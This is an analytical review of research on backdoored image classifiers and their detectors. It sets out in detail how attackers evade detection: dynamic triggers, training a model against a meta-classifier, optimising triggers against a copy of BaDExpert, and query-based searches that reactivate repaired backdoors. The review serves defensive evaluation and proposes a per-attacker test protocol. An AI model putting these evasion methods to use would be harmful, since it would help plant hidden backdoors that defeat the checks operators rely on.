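Salem and colleagues tested three model-level detectors, all on classifiers with a backdoor for every label. This makes the results hard to interpret, especially for Neural Cleanse.

Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, treat a backdoor as a shortcut to one label. For each label *t*, their method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask *m*, which says how strongly the pattern covers each pixel. It minimises

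*loss*(*t*, *f*(*x* with Δ pasted through *m*)) + λ|*m*|

over a set of clean pictures *x*, where *f* is the classifier. The first term is small when the pattern sends the pictures to label *t*, and the second when it covers little of the picture. The weight λ sets the balance, and the search adjusts it so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the pictures. The method then compares the sizes of the patterns for all the labels. An anomaly index measures how far each size is from the median, relative to the typical deviation. If one label has an unusually small pattern and its index is above 2, the method reports a backdoor. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, six backdoored models all scored above 3 and their clean counterparts all scored below 2.

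Neural Cleanse classed every one of Salem and colleagues' models as clean, and some scored lower than clean models. Salem and colleagues suggest that this is because the triggers vary and because every label has a backdoor. The second reason could be enough on its own, since Neural Cleanse detects a backdoored label as an outlier, which works only if most labels are free of backdoors. When Wang and colleagues planted fixed triggers for several labels in a traffic-sign classifier, detection became very difficult once more than 8 of the 43 labels were affected. On handwritten digits, the method could handle at most 3 affected labels out of 10.

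The varying triggers are a less convincing explanation. Neural Cleanse only has to find a small pattern that works on nearly every picture, not the particular square the attacker will use. Each random square is supposed to work on any picture, so a classifier that responds to thousands of them should give the search thousands of acceptable answers. Salem and colleagues could have distinguished between the two explanations by running Neural Cleanse on a model with one target label, but they report only models with many.

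Some triggers defeat this kind of search because no small pattern can reproduce them. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that existing methods for reconstructing triggers assume a static pattern in the pixels, so they miss a backdoor that responds to a change in the style of the whole image.

ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) raises the activity of individual neurons to see whether this pushes the classifier towards one label. It then reconstructs a possible trigger and tests it on clean pictures. Salem and colleagues could run the published version only on CIFAR-10, where it found none of their backdoors. They offer the same two explanations. Here too, a reconstructed square should work on many pictures, so it isn't clear that the variety of triggers caused the failure.

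The third detector, MNTD, uses a meta-classifier, which is a classifier trained to tell clean models from backdoored ones. The defender trains many models of both kinds, using different triggers for the backdoors, and records their outputs on a set of probe inputs. The meta-classifier learns from these outputs. The method doesn't require a fixed trigger, but it may work less well on a kind of backdoor missing from its training examples.

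Salem and colleagues trained 50 meta-classifiers. The average suspicion score fell from 67 for a fixed trigger to 3.1 for random squares, 0.5 for the generator and 1.5 for the conditional generator. Most of the scores were still above the default threshold, so the meta-classifiers flagged the random-squares model 98% of the time, the generator model 74% and the conditional generator model 98%.

The attack got past MNTD only after Salem and colleagues trained the model to evade it, which helped far more than varying the trigger. They built their own meta-classifier from separate data and penalised the conditional-generator model during training whenever this meta-classifier flagged it. Only one of the 50 test meta-classifiers then flagged the model, and the attack success rate and ordinary accuracy each fell by less than 1%.

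### Detectors that process each picture

The tests of STRIP and Februus are more relevant to retrying because both defences run on every query. STRIP depends on the trigger being strong enough to keep working when STRIP overlays other images on the input, and a newly generated square can be as strong as a fixed one.

Salem and colleagues therefore weakened their triggers before testing the conditional generator. They halved the intensity of the patterns during training so that overlays would disrupt them more easily. On the digit images, they also moved the triggers from the corners, which are always black, to the middle, where they overlapped the digit. Without STRIP, the weakened triggers still worked about as well as the originals.

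STRIP scores each picture by the entropy of the classifier's answers, which is low when they agree. For some target labels, the scores of clean and triggered pictures overlapped, so no threshold could catch the triggers without also rejecting many clean pictures. The published graphs show only the label that worked best for the attacker in each dataset. Salem and colleagues don't report results for the other labels, or what share of triggers would pass at a given threshold. An attacker at the office door might find "Alice" one of the harder people to impersonate, but one who tested this before planting the backdoor could choose somebody else.

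This experiment led to the claim about querying the model until it accepts a trigger. It shows that STRIP can fail to distinguish pictures with a suitably trained trigger from clean ones. It doesn't show that changing the trigger helps, because a fixed trigger at half strength might work as well, and Salem and colleagues don't report trying one. STRIP's scores for triggered and clean pictures could also overlap because some pictures always score as clean, whatever trigger they carry.

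Februus tries to remove the trigger from each picture and doesn't reject anything. It works in three stages:

1. A tool called GradCAM produces a heat map of the areas that contributed most to the classifier's answer.
2. Februus cuts out the areas above a set threshold.
3. An image-generating network fills the hole, and the classifier labels the repaired picture.

Doan and colleagues set the threshold to remove as much as possible while reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points. An attempt succeeds if the classifier still gives the target label after the repair.

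On CIFAR-10, Februus reduced the success rate of a fixed flower-shaped trigger from 100% to 0.25%. Salem and colleagues found that it left generated triggers with success rates of 80.5% for random squares, 81.7% for the generator and 72% for the conditional generator.

If attempts were independent, an attacker with a pass rate of 72% would succeed within two attempts about 92% of the time, and within three about 98%. Nobody has shown that they are independent, and Februus might repair the same 28% of pictures every time. The chance of success within two attempts is therefore between 72% and 92% for an attacker who keeps the same picture and draws triggers at random. An attacker who succeeds 72% of the time on the first attempt has little need to retry.

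It is also unclear why Februus did so badly. Doan and colleagues' own tests cast doubt on the natural explanation, that it relies on the trigger being fixed. In a face-recognition model that responded to either of two flag badges, Februus reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 0.01%. When different triggers led to different labels, the rate fell to 0.04%. They also show examples in which Februus removed triggers that had been moved, but they give no success rate for those.

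Februus works only if the trigger stands out on the heat map. Salem and colleagues' triggers do, since their GradCAM images mainly highlight the triggers, so Februus may be failing in its later stages. Salem and colleagues used the public Februus models for CIFAR-10 because the training code was not public, and they don't say whether they adjusted the threshold for their own classifier. The 0.25% they quote for a fixed trigger also matches Doan and colleagues' published result, which came from a different network. The gap between 0.25% and 72% may therefore exaggerate how much the attacker gained by varying the trigger.

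Doan and colleagues added noise to triggered pictures to disrupt Februus's heat map. Large amounts of noise did this, but they also stopped the trigger from activating the backdoor. The same problem could limit an attacker who searches for triggers that Februus will miss.

### Simple changes to the picture

Salem and colleagues also tried their own countermeasures, which included flipping each picture, shrinking it and enlarging it again, and adding a black border before cropping it at a random position. They also tried an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. One trained only on clean pictures may fail to reproduce the trigger. The results below are for CIFAR-10, where the random squares had one target label and the conditional generator had ten.

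| Change made to each picture | ASR, random squares | ASR, conditional generator | Loss of ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | 93.4% | 88.6% | Not significant |
| Shrink to 16 × 16 pixels and enlarge | 57.4% | 66.5% | 15.4 and 15.9 points |
| Add a border and crop at random | 89.2% | 73.2% | 0.25 and 0.7 points |
| Rebuild with an autoencoder | Not tested | About 75% | 4.8 points |

Shrinking disrupts the triggers most, but it lowers accuracy by more than 15 points, which few operators would accept. The other changes reduce accuracy less but leave an attacker with a very good chance of succeeding on the first attempt. Salem and colleagues repeated the flipping, resizing and cropping tests on classifiers that had seen such changes during training, with similar results. The autoencoder worked much better on the handwritten digits, where they report that it stopped the attack with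 a loss of less than 1% in accuracy.

Random cropping has a further weakness against a persistent attacker. The crop changes with every query, so the same file may fail once and succeed the next time, as with the randomised defences described earlier. Salem and colleagues suggest also using the autoencoder to reject any picture that differs too much from its rebuilt version, but they leave this for future work.

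### One trigger for each picture

Nguyen and Tran (2020), in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack*, took a different approach. Their generator computes the trigger from the picture itself, so each picture has its own, and a trigger made for one picture is not supposed to work on another. They train the generator and classifier together, using each training picture in one of three ways:

- In 80% of cases, the picture stays clean and the classifier learns its true label.
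- In 10%, the picture carries its own trigger and the classifier learns the target label.
- In 10%, the picture carries a trigger made for a different picture and the classifier learns the true label.

The last of these is called cross-trigger training. It would teach the classifier at the office door to label a photograph of a stranger "Alice" when it carries the trigger computed for that photograph, but "stranger" when it carries a trigger computed for a different one.

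The generator might still produce the same pattern every time, so Nguyen and Tran add a diversity penalty. If *g*(*x*) is the trigger for picture *x*, the penalty for a pair of pictures is

‖*x* − *x*′‖ / ‖*g*(*x*) − *g*(*x*′)‖.

The diversity loss is large when two different pictures get similar triggers. Without this loss, the generator gave every picture the same pattern. The classifier then had to learn two contradictory answers for the same input, and its accuracy stayed at 10%, no better than guessing among ten classes.

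The complete method worked on more than 99% of test pictures in each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs. When a picture carried another picture's trigger, the classifier gave the true label 95% of the time on MNIST, 88% on CIFAR-10 and 97% on the traffic signs.

Neural Cleanse didn't detect any of the models, which had only one target label. Here the design of the triggers does explain the result, because no single small pattern works on every picture. Nguyen and Tran confirmed this by leaving out cross-trigger training. They kept the diversity penalty, but a trigger made for one picture now worked on others, and Neural Cleanse easily detected the model, with an anomaly index of 9.43. Salem and colleagues' triggers also work on any picture, so it is more doubtful that varying the triggers was enough to let their models pass.

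STRIP failed for a related reason. Overlaying another image changes the picture's content, so the trigger no longer matches it, and the classifier's predictions vary about as much as for a clean picture. Unlike Salem and colleagues, Nguyen and Tran did not have to make the trigger fainter to evade STRIP.

They also tried two methods of repairing the model. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are inactive on clean pictures, but it never left ordinary accuracy substantially higher than the attack success rate. The other method looks for a safer model on a path between two backdoored ones. It never produced a gap of more than 20 percentage points between the error rates on triggered and clean pictures. Heavy smoothing of the pictures reduced ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95% to 35%, while the attack still worked more than 99% of the time.

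Nguyen and Tran examined the heat maps that Februus depends on, but didn't report a test of Februus itself. The heat maps for their own attack spread across the picture, while those for Salem and colleagues' attack clearly showed the trigger.

These results make Nguyen and Tran's attack look stronger than Salem and colleagues', but it is less suitable for retrying. Its generator has no random input, so the same picture always gets the same trigger, and a deterministic detector that rejects the result once will reject it again. The attacker needs a different picture, and a tiny edit may not be enough, because the diversity penalty compares the change in the trigger with the change in the picture. Two nearly identical pictures can therefore have nearly identical triggers without a large penalty.

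An attacker who uploads files can get round this by computing a trigger for a new photograph on each attempt. At a door with a camera, the attacker would have to compute the trigger before the camera takes the picture, and the trigger could fail if the picture differs from the one it was computed for. Salem and colleagues point out that their square triggers can be printed and attached to an object. They also note that their method can make several triggers for the same picture and target label, so the attacker can still use a picture after the defender has obtained one triggered version of it.

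*LIRA*, a later attack by Doan, Lao and colleagues, computes a nearly invisible trigger from each picture, so retries have the same limitation. *Marksman Backdoor* (Doan, Lao and Li, 2022) also lets the attacker choose the target label when making the trigger. (Khoa Doan, the first author of both papers, is not Bao Gia Doan of *Februus*.) With ten classes, Marksman can make nine triggers for the same picture, one for each wrong label, but only one of them produces "Alice", so an attacker who needs that label still has no new trigger to try on that picture.

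| Attack | What determines the trigger | New trigger for the same picture and label? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | Chosen once by the attacker | No |
| Random Backdoor and BaN | Random numbers | Yes |
| c-BaN | Random numbers and the target label | Yes |
| Nguyen and Tran, LIRA | The picture | No |
| Marksman | The picture and the target label | No |

An attacker could probably combine the two approaches by giving a generator random numbers as well as the picture. The classifier would then have to learn to accept many triggers for each picture while ignoring those made for other pictures. None of these papers tests this design, so it isn't known how well it would work.

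### What a defender can do with one captured trigger

A failed attempt may leave the defender with a copy of the trigger. If the trigger is fixed, the defender can extract it from a single picture and use it to repair the model, as Salem and colleagues observe. The defender can also search other inputs for the same pattern to link the attacker's attempts.

Wang and colleagues measured how much knowing the trigger helps in repairing a backdoored model. They took a small sample of clean training pictures, pasted the trigger onto a fifth of them, kept the correct labels and retrained the model for one pass. In four models with ordinary patch triggers, this reduced attack success rates from at least 97% to between 0% and 1.4%. Retraining on clean pictures alone left the rates between 93% and 96%. The repair had little effect on ordinary accuracy in three of the models, but lowered it by about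 six percentage points in the traffic-sign classifier.

A defender can also use the reconstructed trigger to build a filter. Wang and colleagues identified the neurons that responded most strongly to it, then flagged any picture that activated those neurons unusually strongly. With the threshold set to flag 5% of clean pictures, the filter missed fewer than 2% of triggered ones in the same four models.

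There is much less evidence on how much a captured trigger helps a defender when the attacker can make more. In the closest experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a traffic-sign classifier to give the same label to images with a white square in any of nine fixed positions. One round of Neural Cleanse found and patched only one of the nine triggers. After three rounds, all nine worked less than 5% of the time, so some of the repairs must have weakened triggers that the method hadn't found. The squares differed only in position, which may have made this easier.

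Salem and colleagues didn't measure what happens when a defender retrains a model on one captured square. The repair might affect only that pattern, leaving the attacker with plenty of other triggers, or it might weaken the classifier's response to the whole family, so that one failed query could ruin all the later ones. A filter that looked for the exact pixels would be useless against the next random square, but one based on neurons might also catch new patterns that activate the same neurons.

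A captured picture from Nguyen and Tran's attack helps the defender even less. The defender can block that file, but can't confirm that its pattern is a trigger by pasting it onto other pictures, because it usually won't activate the backdoor there. Retraining as Wang and colleagues did is also unlikely to help, because it would mean putting the trigger on other pictures and teaching the classifier their correct labels, which the attacker already did in cross-trigger training.

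## Experiments on detectors that do not rely on a fixed trigger

An attacker can change a trigger's colours, shape and position, but every working version must make the classifier output "Alice". Newer detectors mostly look for signs of that effect rather than for a particular pattern, so a new trigger helps the attacker only if it leaves a different sign.

### A second model that keeps the backdoor

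To build their 2023 detector, BaDExpert, Xie and colleagues gently retrained a copy of a backdoored classifier on a small set of clean pictures with deliberately wrong labels. The copy, which they call the backdoor expert, lost much of its ability to classify ordinary pictures but still gave the target label to triggered ones.

At the office door, the company would run both the original classifier and the expert on each picture. Both should classify a stranger wearing a trigger as "Alice". The original should also classify the real Alice correctly, but the expert may well not. Agreement between the two is therefore a reason to reject the picture.

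BaDExpert also uses a third model, which the defender retrains on clean pictures with correct labels. This one keeps its ordinary accuracy and loses some of the backdoor. If the original classifier's answer is *y*, the score is

(third model's confidence in *y*) / (expert's confidence in *y*),

and BaDExpert rejects pictures with a low score. The defender doesn't need to know what the trigger looks like. In Kaneko's terms, the expert is a rough copy of the verifier, the rule that the backdoored model itself uses to recognise triggers.

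Across 12 attacks on CIFAR-10, BaDExpert reduced the average attack success rate from 97.2% to 5.1%. Ordinary accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points, counting every wrongly rejected picture as an error. The Dynamic attack, whose trigger depends on the picture, had the highest remaining success rate, at 16.3%. Varying the trigger can't fully explain this result, because three other attacks with picture-dependent triggers succeeded at most 2% of the time, and Dynamic's success rate on traffic signs was 0.0%. Each triggered picture was submitted only once in these tests.

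### An attacker who builds the same expert

A supplier who knows about BaDExpert can follow the same recipe. Xie and colleagues found that an attacker's own copy of the expert was about as useful for planning an attack as the defender's, provided both sides used the same training settings. The attacker then searches for a new trigger that minimises

*loss*(*t*) + λ₁*c* + λ₂|*m*|.

The first and last terms come from Neural Cleanse and favour a small trigger that produces the target label *t*. The size |*m*| is the trigger's opacity summed over all pixels. The middle term is new and penalises *c*, the expert's confidence in that label.

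The table shows some of the results on CIFAR-10. The last column is the chance that BaDExpert ranks a triggered picture as more suspicious than a clean one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Backdoor planted in training | Size of the computed trigger | ASR before detection | Triggered picture ranked as more suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 5.3 | 98.1% | 100% |
| Patch | 16.6 | 61.8% | 80.7% |
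| Patch | 36.7 | 82.5% | 65.4% |
| Patch | 59.8 | 94.5% | 57.2% |
| Blended pattern | 11.4 | 11.4% | 63.0% |
| Blended pattern | 59.1 | 96.7% | 36.4% |

The 87% given earlier for the computed patch is an average over eight settings, and BaDExpert did much worse than average against the largest triggers. With the blended backdoor, BaDExpert rated the best computed trigger less suspicious than a clean picture.

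Xie and colleagues conclude that an attacker can evade the detector only by accepting a lower success rate or a more visible trigger. The added visibility may not be much of a drawback. A trigger of size 60 is equivalent to completely covering about 60 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 picture, or 6%. A guard at the door would notice a patch like that on someone's face, but an automated service that accepts uploads might have nobody checking the images.

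Fading the original trigger is much less effective, because the trigger stops working long before it becomes hard to detect. When Xie and colleagues reduced the opacity of a blended trigger from 20% to 10%, its success rate fell from 90.6% to 5.0%, while the detector's ranking score fell only from 99.2% to 94.4%.

The attacker in this experiment computed one trigger in advance and used it on every picture, without retrying. Starting the search from different random patterns might produce many evasive triggers, but nobody measured whether they would fail on the same pictures, and we can't tell from the ranking scores how many would pass at a fixed threshold.

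### Following a picture through the layers

A neural network processes a picture in layers, each of which turns it into a new list of numbers. *TED-LaST* (Mo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the intermediate lists to check how a picture got its label.

Suppose the classifier labels a new picture "Alice". At each layer, the detector ranks all the stored clean pictures by how close they are to the new one, and records the rank of the closest picture of Alice. If the new picture really shows Alice, other pictures of her should be among the nearest at every layer. A picture of a stranger with a trigger starts out closer to pictures of other people and has to move towards those of Alice through the layers, so the rank changes more. An outlier detector for each label compares this sequence of ranks with those of clean pictures that received the same label, giving more weight to the layers that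 best separate that label from the others.

An earlier version, TED, used one outlier detector for all labels and treated every layer equally. TED-LaST is meant to withstand three ways of poisoning the training data that make triggered pictures look more normal inside the network:

- In "Laundry", some triggered training pictures keep their correct labels, so the classifier reacts less strongly to the trigger.
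- In "Slow Release", the training pictures contain only parts of the trigger, and the attacker uses the whole of it after deployment.
- In "Target Mapping", the same trigger leads to different labels, depending on the original class of the picture or on the strength of the trigger.

Mo and colleagues set the threshold to reject about 5% of clean pictures. They report precision and F1 scores, from which we can calculate the share of triggered pictures each detector caught. On CIFAR-10, TED-LaST caught 93% and 91% for two published attacks that combine Laundry with Slow Release, while the older TED caught 57% and 70%. STRIP caught less than 5% in both cases. TED-LaST did worst on that dataset against Slow Release with a form of Target Mapping, catching about 80%.

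A detector that misses one triggered picture in five gives the attacker a pass rate of up to 20%. If attempts were independent, the attacker would have even odds of success within about four tries. However, Mo and colleagues did not test repeated attempts, and the missed pictures may have had something in common, such as a host image that already resembled the target class.

They also tested an attack with generated triggers that work only on pictures from certain classes. TED-LaST separated the triggered pictures from the clean ones perfectly. This is the best evidence here that changing the pattern need not help an attacker, since every trigger generated in that test left a recognisable path through the layers. However, the attackers in these experiments adapted only by poisoning the training data. None used a copy of TED-LaST to compute a trigger with a more ordinary path, as Xie and colleagues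 did with BaDExpert.

### Comparing attention heads

A vision transformer is a network that divides a picture into small squares. In each layer, several "attention heads" separately assign a weight to each square. In *DetectViT*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the heads normally concentrate on different parts of a clean picture, but that a prominent patch draws nearly all of them to the same place. When a faint pattern covers the whole picture, some heads spread their weight over most of the squares while others focus on a few.

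DetectViT measures both effects by calculating how similar the heads' weights are to one another and how much the heads differ in concentration. It takes the highest value of each measure over all the layers and rejects a picture if either value is more than three standard deviations above the average for a small clean sample. The sample can be as small as 64 to 128 pictures and can come from an unrelated dataset. The method adds negligible computation because the network computes the weights anyway.

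Against BadCLIP, an attack on a model that matches pictures with text, DetectViT caught every triggered picture and rejected 0.17% of clean ones. Huang and colleagues also report that it is highly effective against attackers who adapt to it. Three of their four main attacks used optimised patches and the fourth used a blended pattern. They scored each triggered picture once, without retries. The calculation does not depend on the patch's colours or position, so a newly drawn patch that the heads attend to in the same way should fail too. This is an inference from the method, because none of the four attacks generated a fresh patch for each attempt.

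### Repainting one region at a time

All three of these detectors need access to the inside of the model. TRIM, which Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Beyond Small Patches*, introduced in September 2026, needs only the labels it returns. TRIM repairs the picture instead of rejecting it:

1. A segmentation program divides the picture into regions. TRIM leaves out the largest, which probably show the main object or the background.
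2. TRIM repaints one of the remaining regions to match its surroundings, and asks the classifier for a new label.
3. If the label changes, TRIM flags that region. It then restores the picture and repeats the test on the next region.
4. TRIM repaints all the flagged regions together and returns the classifier's answer for the cleaned picture.

At the office door, repainting a stranger's sunglasses might change the classifier's answer from "Alice" to "stranger", so TRIM would remove the sunglasses. TRIM makes no assumption about their colour or shape, but the segmentation program must be able to pick out the regions that contain the trigger.

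Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested several kinds of trigger on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | ASR without TRIM | ASR with TRIM | Ordinary accuracy with TRIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square patch | 97.17% | 3.30% | 87.22% |
| Pattern blended across the picture | 100% | 6.13% | 87.87% |
| Simulated physical patch | 99.99% | 4.70% | 84.50% |
| Patch planted without changing training labels | 99.01% | 1.16% | 82.53% |
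| Dynamic patch | 93.53% | 3.56% | 87.01% |
| Two triggers in one picture | 91.56% | 3.45% | 84.13% |
| Trigger in several separate parts | 88.21% | 2.03% | 84.56% |
| Trigger computed from the picture | 98.12% | 16.34% | 86.03% |

Without TRIM, ordinary accuracy was between 86% and 94%. The dynamic patch, presumably the attack by Salem and colleagues, did hardly any better than the fixed square, so moving and redrawing a patch evidently doesn't stop TRIM from finding it. On ImageNet-10, a set of larger photographs, TRIM reduced the success of the dynamic patch to 5.90%, but this is weak evidence because the attack worked only 10.46% of the time with no defence.

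Triggers computed from the picture, as in Nguyen and Tran's attack, did much better. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy acknowledge this as an important limitation.

The threat model does not require the attacker to interact with the classifier after deployment, and each triggered picture counts once. An attacker who tried again would get an ordinary-looking result every time. After a failed attempt, TRIM would output "stranger" without revealing that it had detected anything.

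### What TRIM remembers

TRIM also stores a numerical description of each region it has checked, labelled as benign or trigger-related. When a new region's similarity to a stored one is above 0.9, where 1 means identical, TRIM can reuse the stored label and skip the repainting. After 1,000 pictures, 10% of regions on CIFAR-10 and 28% on ImageNet-10 still needed repainting.

The memory helps TRIM stop an attacker who reuses a trigger it has already caught. A sufficiently different trigger matches nothing in the memory, so TRIM has to check it from the beginning, which takes longer but doesn't get the trigger accepted. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy partly attribute the 16.34% for picture-dependent triggers to missed matches in the memory, but the repainting test must also have failed in those cases. Their other explanation, that such triggers are harder to isolate as a region, seems more likely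 to be the main one.

A trigger that TRIM wrongly stores as benign could do more damage. TRIM stores a region as benign when repainting it leaves the label unchanged. Suppose a picture contains two different triggers, either of which is enough to make the classifier answer "Alice". Repainting one leaves the other in place, so the label stays the same and TRIM might store both as benign. Later pictures with similar triggers could then skip the check, so one success would make the next more likely even if the attacker learned nothing from it.

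This weakness is an inference from the design. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy warn that TRIM can miss interacting triggers, but they don't report trying to corrupt the memory. Their low success rate for two triggers doesn't rule out the weakness. In the traffic-sign example they describe, the two triggers led to different labels, so removing the dominant one did change the answer.

One experiment suggests that TRIM's memory causes errors. In a test with a patch trigger on a subset of ImageNet-10, lowering the similarity threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 made TRIM reuse old verdicts more freely. The attack's success rate rose from 6.4% to 11.8%, and ordinary accuracy fell from 73.1% to 24.9%. Reusing wrong verdicts would explain both changes, because TRIM would leave some triggers in place and repaint harmless parts of other pictures.

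### A narrow backdoor or a broad one

An attacker who intends to keep trying triggers needs a backdoor that responds to many of them. Such a backdoor might be easier to find before deployment, when a defender can search the model for any pattern that works. An attacker worried about that search might prefer a backdoor that responds to one exact trigger.

Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) tested this choice in *CLIP-Inspector*. They consider a company that pays an outside provider to adapt CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. The provider leaves most of CLIP unchanged and trains only a small added network, in which it can hide a backdoor. CLIP-Inspector is a model-level detector. For each label, it searches for a nearly invisible pattern that pushes 1,000 unrelated pictures towards that label. If one label is unusually easy to reach and its pattern works unusually often,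 it reports a backdoor. It classified 47 of 50 models correctly.

The attacker who knew about this search trained the backdoor in two phases. They first planted it in the usual way and fixed the trigger. They then continued training on clean pictures and pictures with a slightly altered trigger, both with their true labels, and on pictures with the exact trigger and the target label. This should teach the model to ignore every trigger except the original.

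The attack success rate fell by 30–40%, from 99% to an average of 64% on the classes used in training. CLIP-Inspector's reconstructed triggers also became less effective, but they still worked about 70% of the time. Jindal and colleagues count 8 of the 10 models as detected. They exclude one of the other two because its reconstructed trigger worked less than half the time, but the same rule would also exclude a model they count as detected, leaving seven. CLIP-Inspector found the target label in nine of ten models with the ordinary version of this attack, so the attacker gave up about a third of the success rate for a small improvement in concealment.

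The backdoor didn't become very narrow, either. On ImageNet, the attacker's exact trigger worked 72% of the time, while CLIP-Inspector's reconstruction worked 99% on a separate set of pictures. The extra training taught the model to reject random variations of the trigger, but not the patterns a deliberate search can find. This attacker would have had fewer spare triggers to try at random and a lower chance of success on the first attempt, and would probably still have been caught.

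The CLIP-Inspector experiment didn't involve repeated queries. CLIP-Inspector searches for a pattern that works on many pictures, so its result may not extend to triggers that each work on only one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, tried a different search that might suit such triggers better. They alter pictures step by step to move them away from their current label and count the steps until the label changes, since a backdoor should reduce that number. They report detecting all six attacks they tried, including one with picture-specific triggers.

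A backdoor can respond to many triggers even when the training data contained only one. Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, poisoned a classifier with a single trigger, then used a stand-in model to choose other triggers that produced a similar internal representation. They report that these new triggers had a high success rate, although none had appeared in the victim's training data. Someone who checked that data would find only one pattern to filter out. But because the triggers have nearly the same effect inside the network, a detector that examines its layers may catch them all. Feng and colleagues emphasise defences that act on internal representations.

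### From a rate per picture to a rate per attacker

Researchers commonly score an input-level detector by setting it to reject about 5% of clean pictures, then reporting the attack success rate that remains after it removes the triggered pictures it caught. Lee and colleagues do this, for example. This rate is an average over pictures that each carried one trigger, so it doesn't measure what an operator wants to know, which is how likely a particular attacker is to get in before giving up or losing access.

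As in the half-and-half example earlier, the same average can hide very different chances for someone who keeps trying. A test that measured the difference would report *S*(*n*), the share of attackers who succeed at least once in their first *n* attempts. In both cases below, the success rate per input is 5%:

| | *S*(1) | *S*(5) | *S*(20) | *S*(100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five pictures in 100 always pass, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
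| Every attempt has an independent 5% chance | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |

A real detector would probably fall somewhere between the two rows. Its distance from the bottom row would measure how much the failures have in common.

To run such a test, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the detector's threshold on clean pictures and don't adjust it afterwards.
2. Give each simulated attacker one picture, or one person's face, and a maximum number of attempts.
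3. Draw a new trigger for each attempt, and count a success only if the classifier gives the target label and the detector lets the picture through.
4. Keep any memory the defence builds up, as TRIM's does, from one attempt to the next. Restore it to the same starting state before testing another attacker.
5. Record how many rejected queries came before the first success, as well as whether there was one.

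The researcher should repeat this with attackers of different abilities. One might draw triggers at random, another first discard those that fail on a private copy of the system, and a third use each answer to design the next trigger. Xie and colleagues' results suggest that the second attacker could do far better than the first. The researcher should also separately test an attacker who can switch to a new picture after each failure.

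A detector that catches all of 1,000 triggered pictures, each tried once, could still let through about 0.3% of such pictures at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, an attacker who made 231 independent attempts would have an even chance of succeeding at least once. Ruling this out would take a larger test, or a good reason to believe that the failures are not independent.

False alarms accumulate as well. A detector that rejects 5% of clean pictures has a 64% chance of rejecting an honest employee at least once in 20 visits, if the errors are independent. The operator therefore can't lock everyone out after a single rejection, and a test should measure how often honest users would reach the operator's limit on rejections.

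Repeated attempts also leave more evidence for the defender. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) notes that its undetectability tests examine a single snapshot of a model, not a log of its use. An attacker who applied the same secret change to many inputs might leave a recognisable pattern in that log, even if nobody could find the backdoor by studying the model. Using fresh triggers might avoid this repetition. A per-attacker test could check whether it does by giving the defender the whole log.

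## Experiments that look for new working triggers after deployment

Suppose the company retrained its office-door classifier on clean pictures before using it. The classifier now labels a stranger wearing the white square "stranger", so the attacker needs another trigger.

The attacker can look for a working trigger in two ways. In blind redrawing, the attacker makes each new trigger without using the answers to earlier queries. The 2020 claim is about this kind of attempt, and the formula for repeated attempts applies to it if the attempts are independent. In guided search, the attacker uses each answer to choose the next trigger, so the pass rate can rise during the attack.

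Most of the experiments on repaired models concern guided search, and the best-known ones begin with the old trigger.

### What a repair leaves behind

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, argue that common repairs leave a backdoor dormant. The old trigger stops working, but the parts of the network that responded to it still behave much as before.

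To measure this, they compare three models: the backdoored one, the repaired one and a clean one.

1. In each layer of the backdoored model, they find the neurons most closely linked to the trigger.
2. They run triggered pictures through all three models and record the activity of the neurons in those positions.
3. They calculate how similar the repaired model's activity is to the backdoored model's (*S*ᵣ), and do the same for the clean model (*S*꜀).
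4. They rescale the result so that the backdoored model scores 1 and the clean model 0, then average over the layers.

For one layer, the score is

(*S*ᵣ − *S*꜀) / (1 − *S*꜀).

Zhu and colleagues call the average the backdoor existence coefficient. It stayed high in many repaired models whose attack success rate had fallen almost to zero.

The coefficient probably overstates how much of the backdoor survives. A repaired model starts as a copy of the backdoored one, so their neurons still correspond one to one, whereas the neuron in a given position of a separately trained clean model need not have the same function. Some of the similarity may therefore come from the copying. Comparing the repaired models with one another gives better evidence, since they all started as copies of a backdoored model. For most attacks, a new trigger worked more often in the repaired models with higher coefficients.

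### A search that uses the classifier's scores

Zhu and colleagues look for a small change to the old trigger that makes it work again. They use the same change for every picture. If *p*ₜ is the classifier's confidence in the target label and *p*ₒ its confidence in the strongest other label, the search minimises

−log *p*ₜ − log(1 − *p*ₒ),

summed over a sample of triggered pictures. The first term falls as the classifier becomes more confident in the target, and the second as it becomes less confident in the closest rival. In the main experiments, no pixel value could change by more than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 13 of the usual 255 brightness levels.

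An attacker who has the repaired model's weights can calculate which way to adjust each pixel. An attacker who can only send queries has to experiment. For this case, Zhu and colleagues adapted Square Attack, an existing random search for adversarial examples:

1. The attacker takes a sample of triggered pictures and adds an initial change to all of them.
2. The attacker alters the change within one randomly chosen square.
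3. The attacker submits the pictures with the altered change and uses the returned scores to calculate the loss.
4. If the loss has fallen, the attacker keeps the alteration. Otherwise, the attacker discards it.
5. The attacker repeats steps 2 to 4 until nearly every picture gets the target label or the queries run out.

The sample contained 1,000 pictures, with a limit of 10,000 queries for each. The algorithm tests every alteration on the whole sample, so one search could take up to 10 million queries. A smaller sample might be enough, because sample size made little difference to the score-based search in a test with a blended trigger. A search with ten pictures could still take up to 100,000 queries, and the queries would all look very similar, which might help an operator recognise the attack.

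The attacker needs to run this search only once, because it produces a new fixed trigger that the attacker can reuse. Zhu and colleagues measured success on separate test pictures, so a success rate of 75% means that the trigger works on 75% of new pictures, not that 75% of attackers get in within 10,000 attempts.

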